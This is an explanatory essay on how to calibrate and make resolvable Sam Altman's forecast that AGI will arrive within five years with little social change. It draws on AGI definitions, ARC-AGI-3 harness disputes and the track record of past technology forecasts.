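# Predicting AGI within five years and little social change: how to calibrate and express such forecasts

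## The prediction, and what it means for a forecast to be calibrated

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work, though companies and researchers draw the line in different places. Public forecasts about AGI usually concern when it will arrive, and many forecasters expect work, politics and daily life to change drastically soon afterwards. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has made the less common prediction that AGI will arrive within a few years and society will change surprisingly little when it does. Nobody can grade that prediction until its date has passed, but parts of it can be examined much sooner, starting with exactly what he said.

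### What Altman said

Altman made the prediction on Harry Stebbings's podcast, 20VC. The episode page, 20VC's *Sam Altman* (2024), is dated 4 November 2024, so a five-year window runs to about November 2029. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AGI would have 'whooshed by'* quotes the central passage. Altman said that in five years technology would be improving at an "unbelievably rapid rate" and people would be saying that "the AGI moment came and went". He predicted discoveries in AI research and across the rest of science, but "surprisingly little" effect on society.

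His example was the Turing test, in which a computer has to pass for a human in written conversation. He said that five years earlier, people would have denied that computers could soon pass it. Then computers passed it, at least in the popular sense of the test, and life went on much as before.

The press accounts quote the prediction about technology accurately but mostly paraphrase the one about society. Ijaz's *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman Predicts AGI Could Appear Within Five Years* has the same quotation about technology, but both articles quote only two words about society and put the rest in their own words, as AGI's "impact" on society. In Recall's *Sam Altman* (2024), a machine-made summary of the recording, the prediction is that society itself will change surprisingly little. If a war transformed society by 2029 and AGI contributed almost nothing, the "impact" version would be right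 and the "change" version wrong. The "change" version is easier to check because it doesn't require showing what caused the change.

Recall also lists a remark, at 38 minutes 46 seconds, that society will change a great deal in the long term, in ways and at times that are hard to predict. The remark comes less than a minute after the forecast about society, and both articles mention it near the end but not in their headlines.

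Altman had said much the same in January 2024 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where he predicted that AGI would change the world much less than people think. At the New York Times's DealBook Summit in December 2024, he said AGI would come sooner than most people think and would "matter much less" (quoted in Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence*). McKay, in *OpenAI's Altman*, took this as a claim about immediate effects, and the fuller quotation in The Verge supports that reading. Altman expected economic disruption to take longer than people think because society has a lot of inertia. He said perhaps not much would change for the first couple of years, "and then maybe a lot changes".

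The DealBook version allows for large change later, possibly within the five-year window. The Verge notes that Altman had recently teased the possibility of AGI as soon as 2025. If it had arrived then, a couple of years of little change would have ended in 2027, and the period in which "maybe a lot changes" would cover 2028 and most of 2029. If AGI arrives in 2028, the years of little change run past the end of the window. The podcast and DealBook forecasts therefore agree only if AGI comes fairly late, or if "a couple of years" means more than two.

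Through 2025 Altman kept making the same kind of forecast. In February he wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that life will go on mostly the same in the short run, and that long-term changes to society and the economy "will be huge". In June he wrote in "The Gentle Singularity" that the 2030s may not be wildly different in the most important ways.

The fullest restatement is in a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, a 2025 interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Altman said that AGI will go "whooshing by" and that the world will not change by "the impossible amount that you would think it should", because people and societies adapt far better than anyone expects. His example was the Turing test, which he said the world panicked over for a week or two before carrying on. But he also predicted that within two years, by 2027 and so well inside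 the forecast's window, AI models would be making important scientific discoveries. He called that "a big change", and said he expected "some really bad stuff" to happen because of the technology. Taking the interview as a whole, "little change" has to be compatible with markedly faster scientific progress and some serious accidents or misuse.

Altman has a stake in how people use the word AGI. Beebom reports that many analysts suspect him of playing AGI down to end OpenAI's exclusive technology-sharing partnership with Microsoft. The Verge objects that OpenAI's leaders now seem to use "superintelligence" for what they used to call AGI, which the company's charter once said would "automate the great majority of intellectual labor". Neither charge makes the forecast wrong, but the second affects how to judge it, because a lower bar for AGI makes both an early arrival and a muted effect more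 likely.

### A capability claim and a social claim

The November 2024 forecast contains two claims, and one could be true without the other. The capability claim is that by about November 2029 AGI will exist and will no longer be news. The social claim is that society will have changed less by then than people expected.

If AI progress stalls and society stays much as it was in 2024, that won't vindicate Altman, because he predicted little social change despite AGI. If AGI arrives and puts millions of people out of work within a year, he will have been right about the technology but wrong about its social effects, the part that made his prediction unusual. If systems that fall well short of AGI change society a great deal, he will have been wrong about both the technology and its effects.

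A probability is a number between 0% and 100% that expresses how likely a forecaster thinks an event is. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another has happened, such as the probability of little social change if AGI is developed. A base rate is how often similar events happened or similar forecasts came true in the past, and forecasters use it as a starting probability before they look at the particular case.

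The chance that the whole forecast comes true is the chance of AGI by the date, multiplied by the chance of little social change given AGI:

P(AGI and little change) = P(AGI) × P(little change, given AGI)

If, to use made-up figures, the chance of AGI by 2029 is 50% and the chance of little social change given AGI is 40%, the chance of both is 20%. Someone could therefore find each part fairly plausible and still have to think the combination unlikely. The second figure has to be conditional on AGI because the overall chance of little social change by 2029 includes futures without AGI, where little change is easiest to imagine.

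Deployment, meaning how widely people use AI systems, connects what the systems can do (capability) to how much life changes as a result (social change). In the a16z interview, Altman described a large gap between capability and deployment. He said that most of the world still thinks of AI as whatever ChatGPT can do, that programmers who use Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, think those people have no idea what is going on, and that a few scientists think the same of the programmers. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a critical reading of Altman's June essay, the blogger thezvi similarly argues that the world has seen so few AI-run scams and so little of a productivity boom because people mostly do not try things and do not know what is possible. If Altman and thezvi are right, the capability claim could come true years before anyone can fairly test the social one.

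### Less than whose expectation?

"Surprisingly little" change has no meaning until someone says how much change was expected. Suppose people expected AGI to eliminate a third of office jobs within five years, and it eliminated a tenth. That would be surprisingly little compared with what they expected, but it would still be a severe shock to the labour market.

Altman's baseline seems to be very high. When he spoke to a16z of an "impossible amount" of change, his host Ben Horowitz added that it would not be the singularity, and Altman agreed. The singularity is the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that human life changes beyond recognition. Almost any future would involve little change compared with that, including one in which the economy grows at twice its usual pace. A forecast of little change with that baseline is almost sure to be right, so the listener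 learns very little from it.

One alternative baseline is OpenAI's own earlier language. According to Beebom, Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that the technology could "go quite wrong", and OpenAI wrote that year of serious risks from AGI. Another is what experts or the general public expected in 2024, so far as surveys recorded it. A third is the amount of change in an ordinary five-year period, though this would show only whether change was small, not whether anyone was surprised.

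The baseline also has to be what people would have predicted had they known that AGI was coming. Someone who thought in 2024 that AGI was decades away probably expected a fairly ordinary 2029, so an ordinary 2029 will not surprise them. Altman's Turing-test example depends on this conditional baseline, since the people in it did not believe that computers would pass.

Fixing the baseline from records made before the event also guards against forgetting. If Altman is right that people adapt quickly, they will also quickly forget what they once found strange. Asked in 2029 whether society has changed much, they may say no because they have grown used to the changes. Altman's own impressions already vary with the setting. In December 2025, he said on *The Tonight Show* that one of his worries was "just the rate of change" (Fortune, 2025). His two views are consistent, since change may be worryingly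 fast and still slower than the singularity. But someone trying to decide whether society had changed surprisingly little would get very different impressions from the two remarks.

### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated when events happen as often as her stated probabilities imply. Suppose she gives a 70% chance to each of ten unrelated events, such as an election result, a company merger and a product launch. If seven happen, then on that evidence she is well calibrated at 70%. If only four happen she looks overconfident, and if all ten happen she looks too cautious.

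Ten forecasts are a small sample, however. If the events are independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives each a 70% chance will see exactly seven happen only about 27% of the time, and between six and eight about 70% of the time. A much worse forecaster, whose "70%" events happen half the time, will still get seven or more in about 17% of such sets. Luck matters much less with a hundred forecasts, where the worse forecaster would get seventy or more in fewer than one in ten thousand sets.

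A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. A good forecaster also gives high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't.

A single forecast is not enough to judge calibration, which compares stated probabilities with how often the predicted events happen. The November 2024 forecast will have come true or failed by the end of 2029, but neither result will show whether a person who gave it 70% was calibrated. One outcome can conclusively refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. The Davos, 20VC, DealBook and a16z versions of Altman's prediction differ in detail but will largely succeed or fail together, so they count as roughly one forecast.

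Altman also gave no probability. "I think" and "it looks like" could mean 60% or 95%. In the June essay, he wrote that 2027 "may" bring robots that do tasks in the real world, which Thezvi considers a bold prediction apart from the "may". Saying that something may happen rules nothing out. To produce a forecast that can be scored later, someone else has to estimate what probability the evidence supports.

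### What anyone can check before 2029

For many decades, people have predicted when technologies would arrive and how they would affect society, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to give a base rate. Altman's forecast may turn out better than the average forecast of its type, but we should start from that average and give a reason for any departure from it.

We can check whether a forecast is coherent without new data. The probability that AGI arrives within five years and society changes little cannot be higher than the probability of either claim alone. Both claims also have to use the same definition of AGI. A forecaster can easily have a modest system in mind when arguing that AGI will come soon, and a formidable one when arguing that its small effect will be surprising. If AGI means a modest system throughout, little social change is likely but unsurprising, because few people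 expected such a system to transform society. The forecast is striking if AGI means a formidable system throughout, but then each claim is harder to believe.

By October 2026, nearly two of the five years have passed, and there are early measurements of what AI systems can do, how many people and firms use them, and what has happened to jobs and output. These can't settle the forecast, but they can raise or lower its probability. In Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*, Altman suggests that the AGI moment may already have passed. Whether that claim is justified depends on what counts as AGI, which he did not specify in November 2024.

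## Write the prediction as questions that can be settled

Because Altman defined neither AGI nor "surprisingly little", two people could look at the same world in 2029 and disagree about whether he was right. To prevent this, forecasters write resolution criteria, which are rules for deciding whether a forecast came true. Usable criteria specify a date, a measure, a threshold and a judge. "AI will put a lot of people out of work" has none of these, while "The US unemployment rate for October 2029 will be above 8%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics" has all four.

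### What counts as AGI

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a demanding definition of AGI. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

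The word "every" makes this definition very hard to satisfy. A system that beat the best lawyers, programmers and accountants would still fail if it were a mediocre air traffic controller. A footnote in the same article instead requires the system to exceed "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which demands more on each task but lets the system fail at some of them.

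The forecasting website Metaculus has two AGI questions with much more concrete tests. An early version of the easier one, about "weakly general AI", is Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. It requires a single system that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational programs;
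- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with pronouns that take common sense to interpret;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions exam, from images of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

A credible statement by the developers can settle the question. If people dispute it, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing vote.

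The harder Metaculus question is about the "first general AI system". According to a mirror of it, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, the Turing test lasts two hours, includes images and audio, and has judges who are told to ask difficult questions. At least some humans can complete the tasks, whereas a typical graduate could easily do everything in the weaker version. But a system could pass a two-hour test and still be unable to run a project for a month, so even this question is a poor measure of whether AI could replace an office worker.

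The research group AI Impacts asks AI researchers about two further milestones. High-level machine intelligence arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone adopts them.

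A system with no robot body that cost four times as much as a human professional could meet LEAP's definition but neither of AI Impacts' definitions. OpenAI's charter sets a lower bar than LEAP or AI Impacts, because it requires AGI to outperform humans only at "most" economically valuable work, which could leave out nearly half of such work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* quotes the charter's full definition: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

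By a loose enough definition, AGI has already arrived. The Czech news report *Je hotovo. Umělá inteligence dosáhla lidské úrovně, tvrdí část vědců*, from EuroZprávy.cz, describes a *Nature* article that makes this claim about the systems available in early 2026. The article argues that if general intelligence required expertise in every field, Einstein wouldn't have had it. LEAP's experts, however, have to consider every non-physical occupation, and their median date is 2050.

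But definitions don't explain all the disagreement. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that people with similar training who use the same definition and data still often reach very different dates. Agreeing on a definition makes it possible to see what else they disagree about.

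### A 69-year gap within one survey

AI Impacts' survey results show how much a forecast date can depend on the question. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities for a milestone. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. That year was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour.

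The gap is hard to justify because occupations consist of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation. Yet every survey in the series has shown the same pattern. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first, in which researchers put full automation of labour 122 years away, roughly 77 years after high-level machine intelligence.

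Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the answers differed. The two sets of questions differed in more than their definitions. Only the machine intelligence questions told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the labour question, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some respondents may also not have considered physical work until they read the word "occupations", or may have answered about adoption although the question told them not to.

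The last mistake is easy to make. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring "economic deployment", which contradicts the survey's instruction. (They say language models did most of the drafting and researchers checked it.) Beliefs about technology can hardly explain a gap of 69 years, so the way the survey asked its questions probably produced most of it, but nobody has shown which difference between the questions mattered.

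There is better evidence about the effect of the answer format, because the survey assigned it at random. Half of the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's forecasts reached 50% in 17 years and the second group's in 34, although the definition was identical. A forecaster can check herself the same way by writing down her probability of AGI by November 2029 and, on another day, the year by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not. If her answers are 40% and 2045, she probably has to revise one of them.

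### How to measure change in society

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, can overstate or understate a technology's economic effects, although it is the obvious way to measure them. Building data centres raises GDP before anyone uses them, while a free AI tutor that replaces a paid one may lower it. GDP also doesn't show who receives the income, so an economy could grow quickly while most people's wages fell.

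The unemployment rate is closer to what many people fear. It is the share of the labour force that has no job and is looking for one, so it misses people who give up looking and people who lose a well-paid office job and take a worse one. The labour force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, does fall when people give up. It also falls when a population ages, so the rate for people aged 25 to 54 is more informative than the rate for all adults. Neither rate measures pay, hours or what people do at work.

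The forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale is much broader, ranking technologies by their overall effect on society. The Forecasting Research Institute places credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at 8 (the century), agriculture at 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10 (the epoch). In principle the scale covers politics, friendship and everything else that economic statistics leave out. But no instrument measures this overall effect, so every score is an opinion. The scale also rates how important a technology is, not how quickly it takes effect, so AI could eventually deserve an 8 and still have changed little by 2029. LEAP asks its panel about 2040, so its answers are hard to apply to Altman's five years.

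Polls measure whether people have noticed a change. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, and the share who mention technology or AI indicates how much of a political issue it has become. But a war or a burst of inflation can crowd technology out of the answers, and people don't list changes they welcome. People can also worry about a change years before it happens, or about one that never happens.

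### One model, two scores

A question can have a date and a numerical threshold and still not have a clear answer. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games in which an AI system has to work out the rules and goals for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for the model OpenAI released in September 2026. If someone had asked in July whether any AI system would score 90% by the end of the year, the answer would now depend on which score counted.

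The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes each game to the model and returns its moves. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses long histories to make them fit. The harness mattered far more than the model's reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best Standard score.

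OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out the game again after every move because the harness discarded its reasoning. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that tests should use the settings its customers use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize also holds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

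Both positions are reasonable. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies or tracking progress over time. For Altman's capability claim, I would lean towards the other harness, since people use these systems with memory switched on. Either way, a forecaster has to choose a harness before seeing the scores and use it throughout. The most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two figures came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score still rose very sharply, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

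"Human level" has the same problem, so a question that uses the term needs to specify which humans. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, but that doesn't mean a typical person solves them all. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said in a statement on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that Astra had effectively reached human parity. He compared Astra with the median number of moves among people who finished each level, which leaves out everyone who gave up.

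### When later opinion is the judge

When no test seems adequate, a question can be settled by a panel's judgment. LEAP does this for AGI by asking for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panelists will agree that AGI exists. This makes the forecast partly a prediction about people's opinions. Panelists who grow used to capable machines may expect more of them, and AGI could then meet the written criteria without most panelists agreeing that it exists.

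Reactions to Astra differed so much that the result of a September 2026 poll on whether it was AGI would have depended heavily on who answered. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may look back on it as the first AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that analysts at the research firm Forrester call it an early form of competent AGI, while the AGI Society thinks the published evidence doesn't yet justify the label.

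LEAP's dates are also easy to misread because its question makes them conditional. The median expert gives an 80% chance that a majority will agree by 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, a 50% chance that they will agree by 2050. Someone who held both views would put the overall chance of agreement by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so her even-odds date would be later than 2050.

An earlier LEAP question caused an open dispute. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI and asked what percentage of panelists at the end of 2030 would choose each one "as best matching the general level of AI progress", as quoted in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025). The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, which the institute's report originally presented as a 23% chance that rapid progress would happen.

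Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 85% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 25% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her expected share is 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 25%, or 37%, so reading her answer as her chance of rapid progress would nearly double it. Some panelists probably did answer with their own probabilities, and at least one later said so. Nobody can therefore recover the panel's real view from the results.

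The words "best matching" also make the votes harder to interpret, because "slow" is the best match even if progress falls short of all three descriptions. *A major flaw* argues that the slow scenario already describes something close to AGI, so a panelist can vote for it without expecting those capabilities.

The institute accepted the criticism of its wording and now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question itself, arguing that researchers can score a prediction about a future vote but not a private opinion about whether progress was "rapid". That is a good reason to ask about the vote, but the survey could also have asked each panelist for her own probability.

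A careful question also names a substitute judge or data source, because the original may disappear before the deadline. LEAP's planned surveys run only through 2028, a year short of Altman's date. Metaculus resolved *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* as "Ambiguous", and its question about weakly general AI refers to the same medal. The United States has no official unemployment rate for October 2025 because of a government shutdown.

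### Six questions for November 2029

The following questions restate the November 2024 forecast so that a stranger could settle it. All close on 30 November 2029, and the economic questions use figures as first published, because agencies revise them for years.

1. **Strict AGI:** does a commercially available system meet LEAP's main definition? Nobody can test every occupation, so the organisers draw 30 non-physical ones at random from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Professionals in each field compare the system's work with that of a 90th-percentile colleague without knowing which is which. The answer is yes only if the system passes in all 30. A system that fails in one occupation in ten has about a 4% chance of slipping through (0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times). If nobody pays for the test, a panel chosen in 2026 votes on the same written criteria.

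2. **Loose AGI:** has Metaculus settled its question on weakly general AI with a date inside the window? I chose it because the criteria are public and the judges have no particular stake in Altman's forecast. It also resembles his own example, since a Turing test is one of its four parts. If Metaculus declares the question ambiguous, this one is void and nobody scores a point.

3. **Output:** has US GDP, after inflation, grown by more than 5% over the latest four quarters on record? Growth of 2% to 3% is ordinary, so this is about double the usual pace. Since 1984 the economy has exceeded 5% in only one calendar year, 2021, when it was recovering from the pandemic.

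4. **Unemployment:** is the average of the latest three monthly US rates above 8%? The recessions of 1990–91 and 2001 never pushed the rate that high, so a mild downturn wouldn't trigger it. Since 1948 the rate has exceeded 8% in fewer than one month in ten.

5. **Participation:** is the US participation rate for people aged 25 to 54 below 80%, again averaged over three months? It was between 83% and 84% in late 2024 and stayed above 80% throughout the long slump after the 2008 financial crisis. A fall below 80% would mean that more than four million people in their prime working years had left the labour force, and question 4 would miss them.

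6. **Public concern:** do at least 10% of Americans name technology or AI as the country's most important problem, averaged over Gallup's latest three surveys? Respondents have to think of the answer themselves, so one in ten would make it a major political issue. With about 1,000 people in each survey, a true share of 10% would typically produce an average within about one percentage point of that figure. A result of 9% or 11% would be too close to mean much, but the rule still settles it.

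Society counts as having changed little if the answers to questions 3 to 6 are all no. This follows the version of Altman's forecast that concerns change from any cause, so a severe recession unrelated to AI could make the forecast false. The thresholds lie well outside the ordinary range to make that less likely. If each had a 5% chance of being crossed for reasons unrelated to AI, and the four were independent, the chance that at least one would be crossed is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Unemployment and participation tend to worsen together, so the true figure would be somewhat lower.

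The judges should also record when each AGI question resolved to yes. If that happens in October 2029, economic statistics showing little change a month later will be almost no evidence about AGI's effects, because those effects will have had hardly any time to appear.

These thresholds measure only whether change was large. To set a baseline for "surprisingly", the organisers also have to ask people conditional questions now, such as "If a system meets the strict definition by the end of 2028, what will the US unemployment rate be in late 2029?"

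## Start from the record of past technology forecasts

A base rate for any of these questions has to come from a reference class, a group of earlier cases that resemble the present one. For the November 2024 forecast, the obvious reference class is other predictions about technology. Several researchers have checked every item in old sets of such predictions and counted how many came true.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

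In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which became a founding text of professional long-range forecasting. It listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. They wrote that responsible people could argue for the "great likelihood" of each one, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90% to 95% of cases.

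After 2000, Richard Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to independently rate the listed predictions on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". A prediction counted as accurate if its average rating was "a good prediction" or better. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a review for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, reports that about 45% met that standard. The experts gave high marks to "pervasive business use of computers" and to satellite broadcasts received at home, and the lowest marks to human hibernation lasting months or years and to the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

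Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, so they may not have expected 90% of the list to come true. Muehlhauser resolves this with the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have considered the innovations on the main list more than 83% likely. If they had been well calibrated, at least 83 of the 100 would have arrived, but about 45 did.

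That is strong evidence that the forecasters were overconfident, but it doesn't show that they were bad at choosing innovations. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same 100 items, so we can't tell whether 45% was a poor result or an impressive one. Many items were also vague. The judges disagreed about "new techniques for keeping physically fit", for example, though they largely agreed about satellite broadcasts.

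Accuracy varied widely between fields. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) sorted the predictions into nine fields and found that about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct. The overall figure was 45%, so the other eight fields combined must have scored below that. There are two reasons for some caution in applying the 80% to AI forecasts. The 100 predictions average only 11 per field, so judging two or three of them differently would change a field's score a great deal. Computing was also singled out after the results were known, and the best of nine groups would usually do worse in a second test, because luck helped to put it on top.

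### Why Ray Kurzweil's graders disagree

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has made so many dated predictions that several people have graded them, and their results differ widely. Kurzweil gave himself the highest grade. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009, and according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he later judged 89 of 108 predictions "entirely correct" and another 13 "essentially correct", for a total of 94%.

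For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong split the book's account of 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them. In one group of nine volunteers, 42% of the ratings were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A second group was harsher, with 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. The New Atlantis reports that Alex Knapp of Forbes also found most of the predictions for 2009 wrong. The programmer Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of several futurists in 2022, counted 4 of 59 Kurzweil predictions as correct, or 7%.

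The gap is partly due to Luu and Armstrong grading different predictions. Luu used a Wikipedia list that covered several of Kurzweil's books and ran up to 2019. He chose it because one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited it as proof of 86% accuracy.

The graders also followed different rules. Luu read each prediction as written and counted a near miss as a miss, whereas Armstrong's volunteers could call a near miss "weakly true". Armstrong told them not to mark a prediction down for being trivial, so "Computers will get faster" would count as a success. Luu graded trivial predictions too, but noted that most of Kurzweil's hits were dull, such as his prediction that no giant economic collapse would stop growth.

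A forecaster's accuracy score also depends on how the scorer divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and one of his volunteers marked the first false and the second true. Those marks make the sentence 50% accurate, even though its only bold claim was marked false.

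The method of combining ratings also affects the result. Volunteers later graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and 12% of all their ratings were "true". Luu considers that figure meaningless because volunteers skipped predictions at will. He averaged the ratings for each prediction and found that only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true". But a few dissenting ratings pull a prediction's average towards the middle of the scale, so averaging reduces the number of clear failures as well as clear successes. Only 32 of the 105 averages rounded to "false".

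None of these percentages is Kurzweil's true accuracy, but a strict grading is the better guide for someone using the six questions for November 2029, because those questions also give no credit for a near miss.

In Luu's other scores, accuracy varied greatly with the kind of prediction. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. Steve Yegge, a software engineer writing about his own industry in 2004, got about half of nine predictions right, most of them about the next five to ten years. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his public bets, mostly by betting against rash claims. Luu took the futurists from a ready-made list but picked Yegge and Caplan from memory because he thought they had done well, so the scores probably exaggerate the difference between the two groups.

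Caplan has won every bet he has made against dramatic change, but he could decline any bet he didn't like. His record shows that some people make wild claims and that a careful person can spot them, not that "little will change" is usually a safe prediction. It therefore supports Altman's social claim less than it seems to.

### Larger samples

George Wise examined that question with a much broader sample in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976), which compared Americans' predictions from those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more accurate than predictions of change. Seeming cautious is therefore not enough reason to give a forecast of little change a high probability.

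Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technologies significantly less well than they predicted the technologies themselves, which is a reason to have less confidence in the social half of Altman's forecast. Wise found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy and that expertise in the particular subject made no difference, though someone who builds AI systems may still have good reasons for a view about what those systems will soon do.

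Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the length of time ahead had a statistically significant influence. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were more accurate than qualitative methods, such as expert judgment, especially at predicting when something would happen. Forecasts for the near future were more accurate than those for the distant future.

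Altman's forecast has the advantage of covering only five years, compared with the 33 that Kahn and Wiener attempted. It is weaker because he gave no quantitative method in the interview, though a forecaster who agrees with his date could still support it with one.

### Early predictions about thinking machines

Sceptics of AI forecasts often point to the field's first two decades. Muehlhauser (2016) separately reviewed that period and traced the best-known predictions to their original sources. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would write music that critics found aesthetically valuable. The chess prediction took forty years to come true, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, another founder, said that machines might surpass human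 general intelligence "within our lifetime". By 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that in 1978 machines would begin designing better machines and set off an explosion of scientific progress. In 1970 he put the arrival of an "ultraintelligent machine" at around 1994, give or take ten years. In eight years, he had postponed his date by about sixteen. Luu found the same habit in Kurzweil, who in 2001 predicted unlimited life expectancy by 2011 and by 2016 had changed the date to 2029. Postponing a predicted date by more years than have passed is a warning sign that anyone can check for before the deadline.

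Simon's most quoted prediction, from 1960, resembles Altman's more than its reputation suggests, because it combined a bold claim about capability with a moderate one about society. Simon wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, he predicted that people would keep many jobs anyway, because employers would automate the tasks in which machines had the greatest comparative advantage and leave people the rest. He expected people to remain in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services, and to be only "somewhat less involved" in the daily work of organisations. Machines with the capability he predicted didn't arrive by 1980, so his prediction about jobs couldn't be tested.

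Simon and Minsky were more optimistic than most of their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years. Another 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 (the figures are rounded). By most definitions, no such machine existed when the 50 years ended in 2022, so the largest group was right, but nearly three in five respondents were too optimistic.

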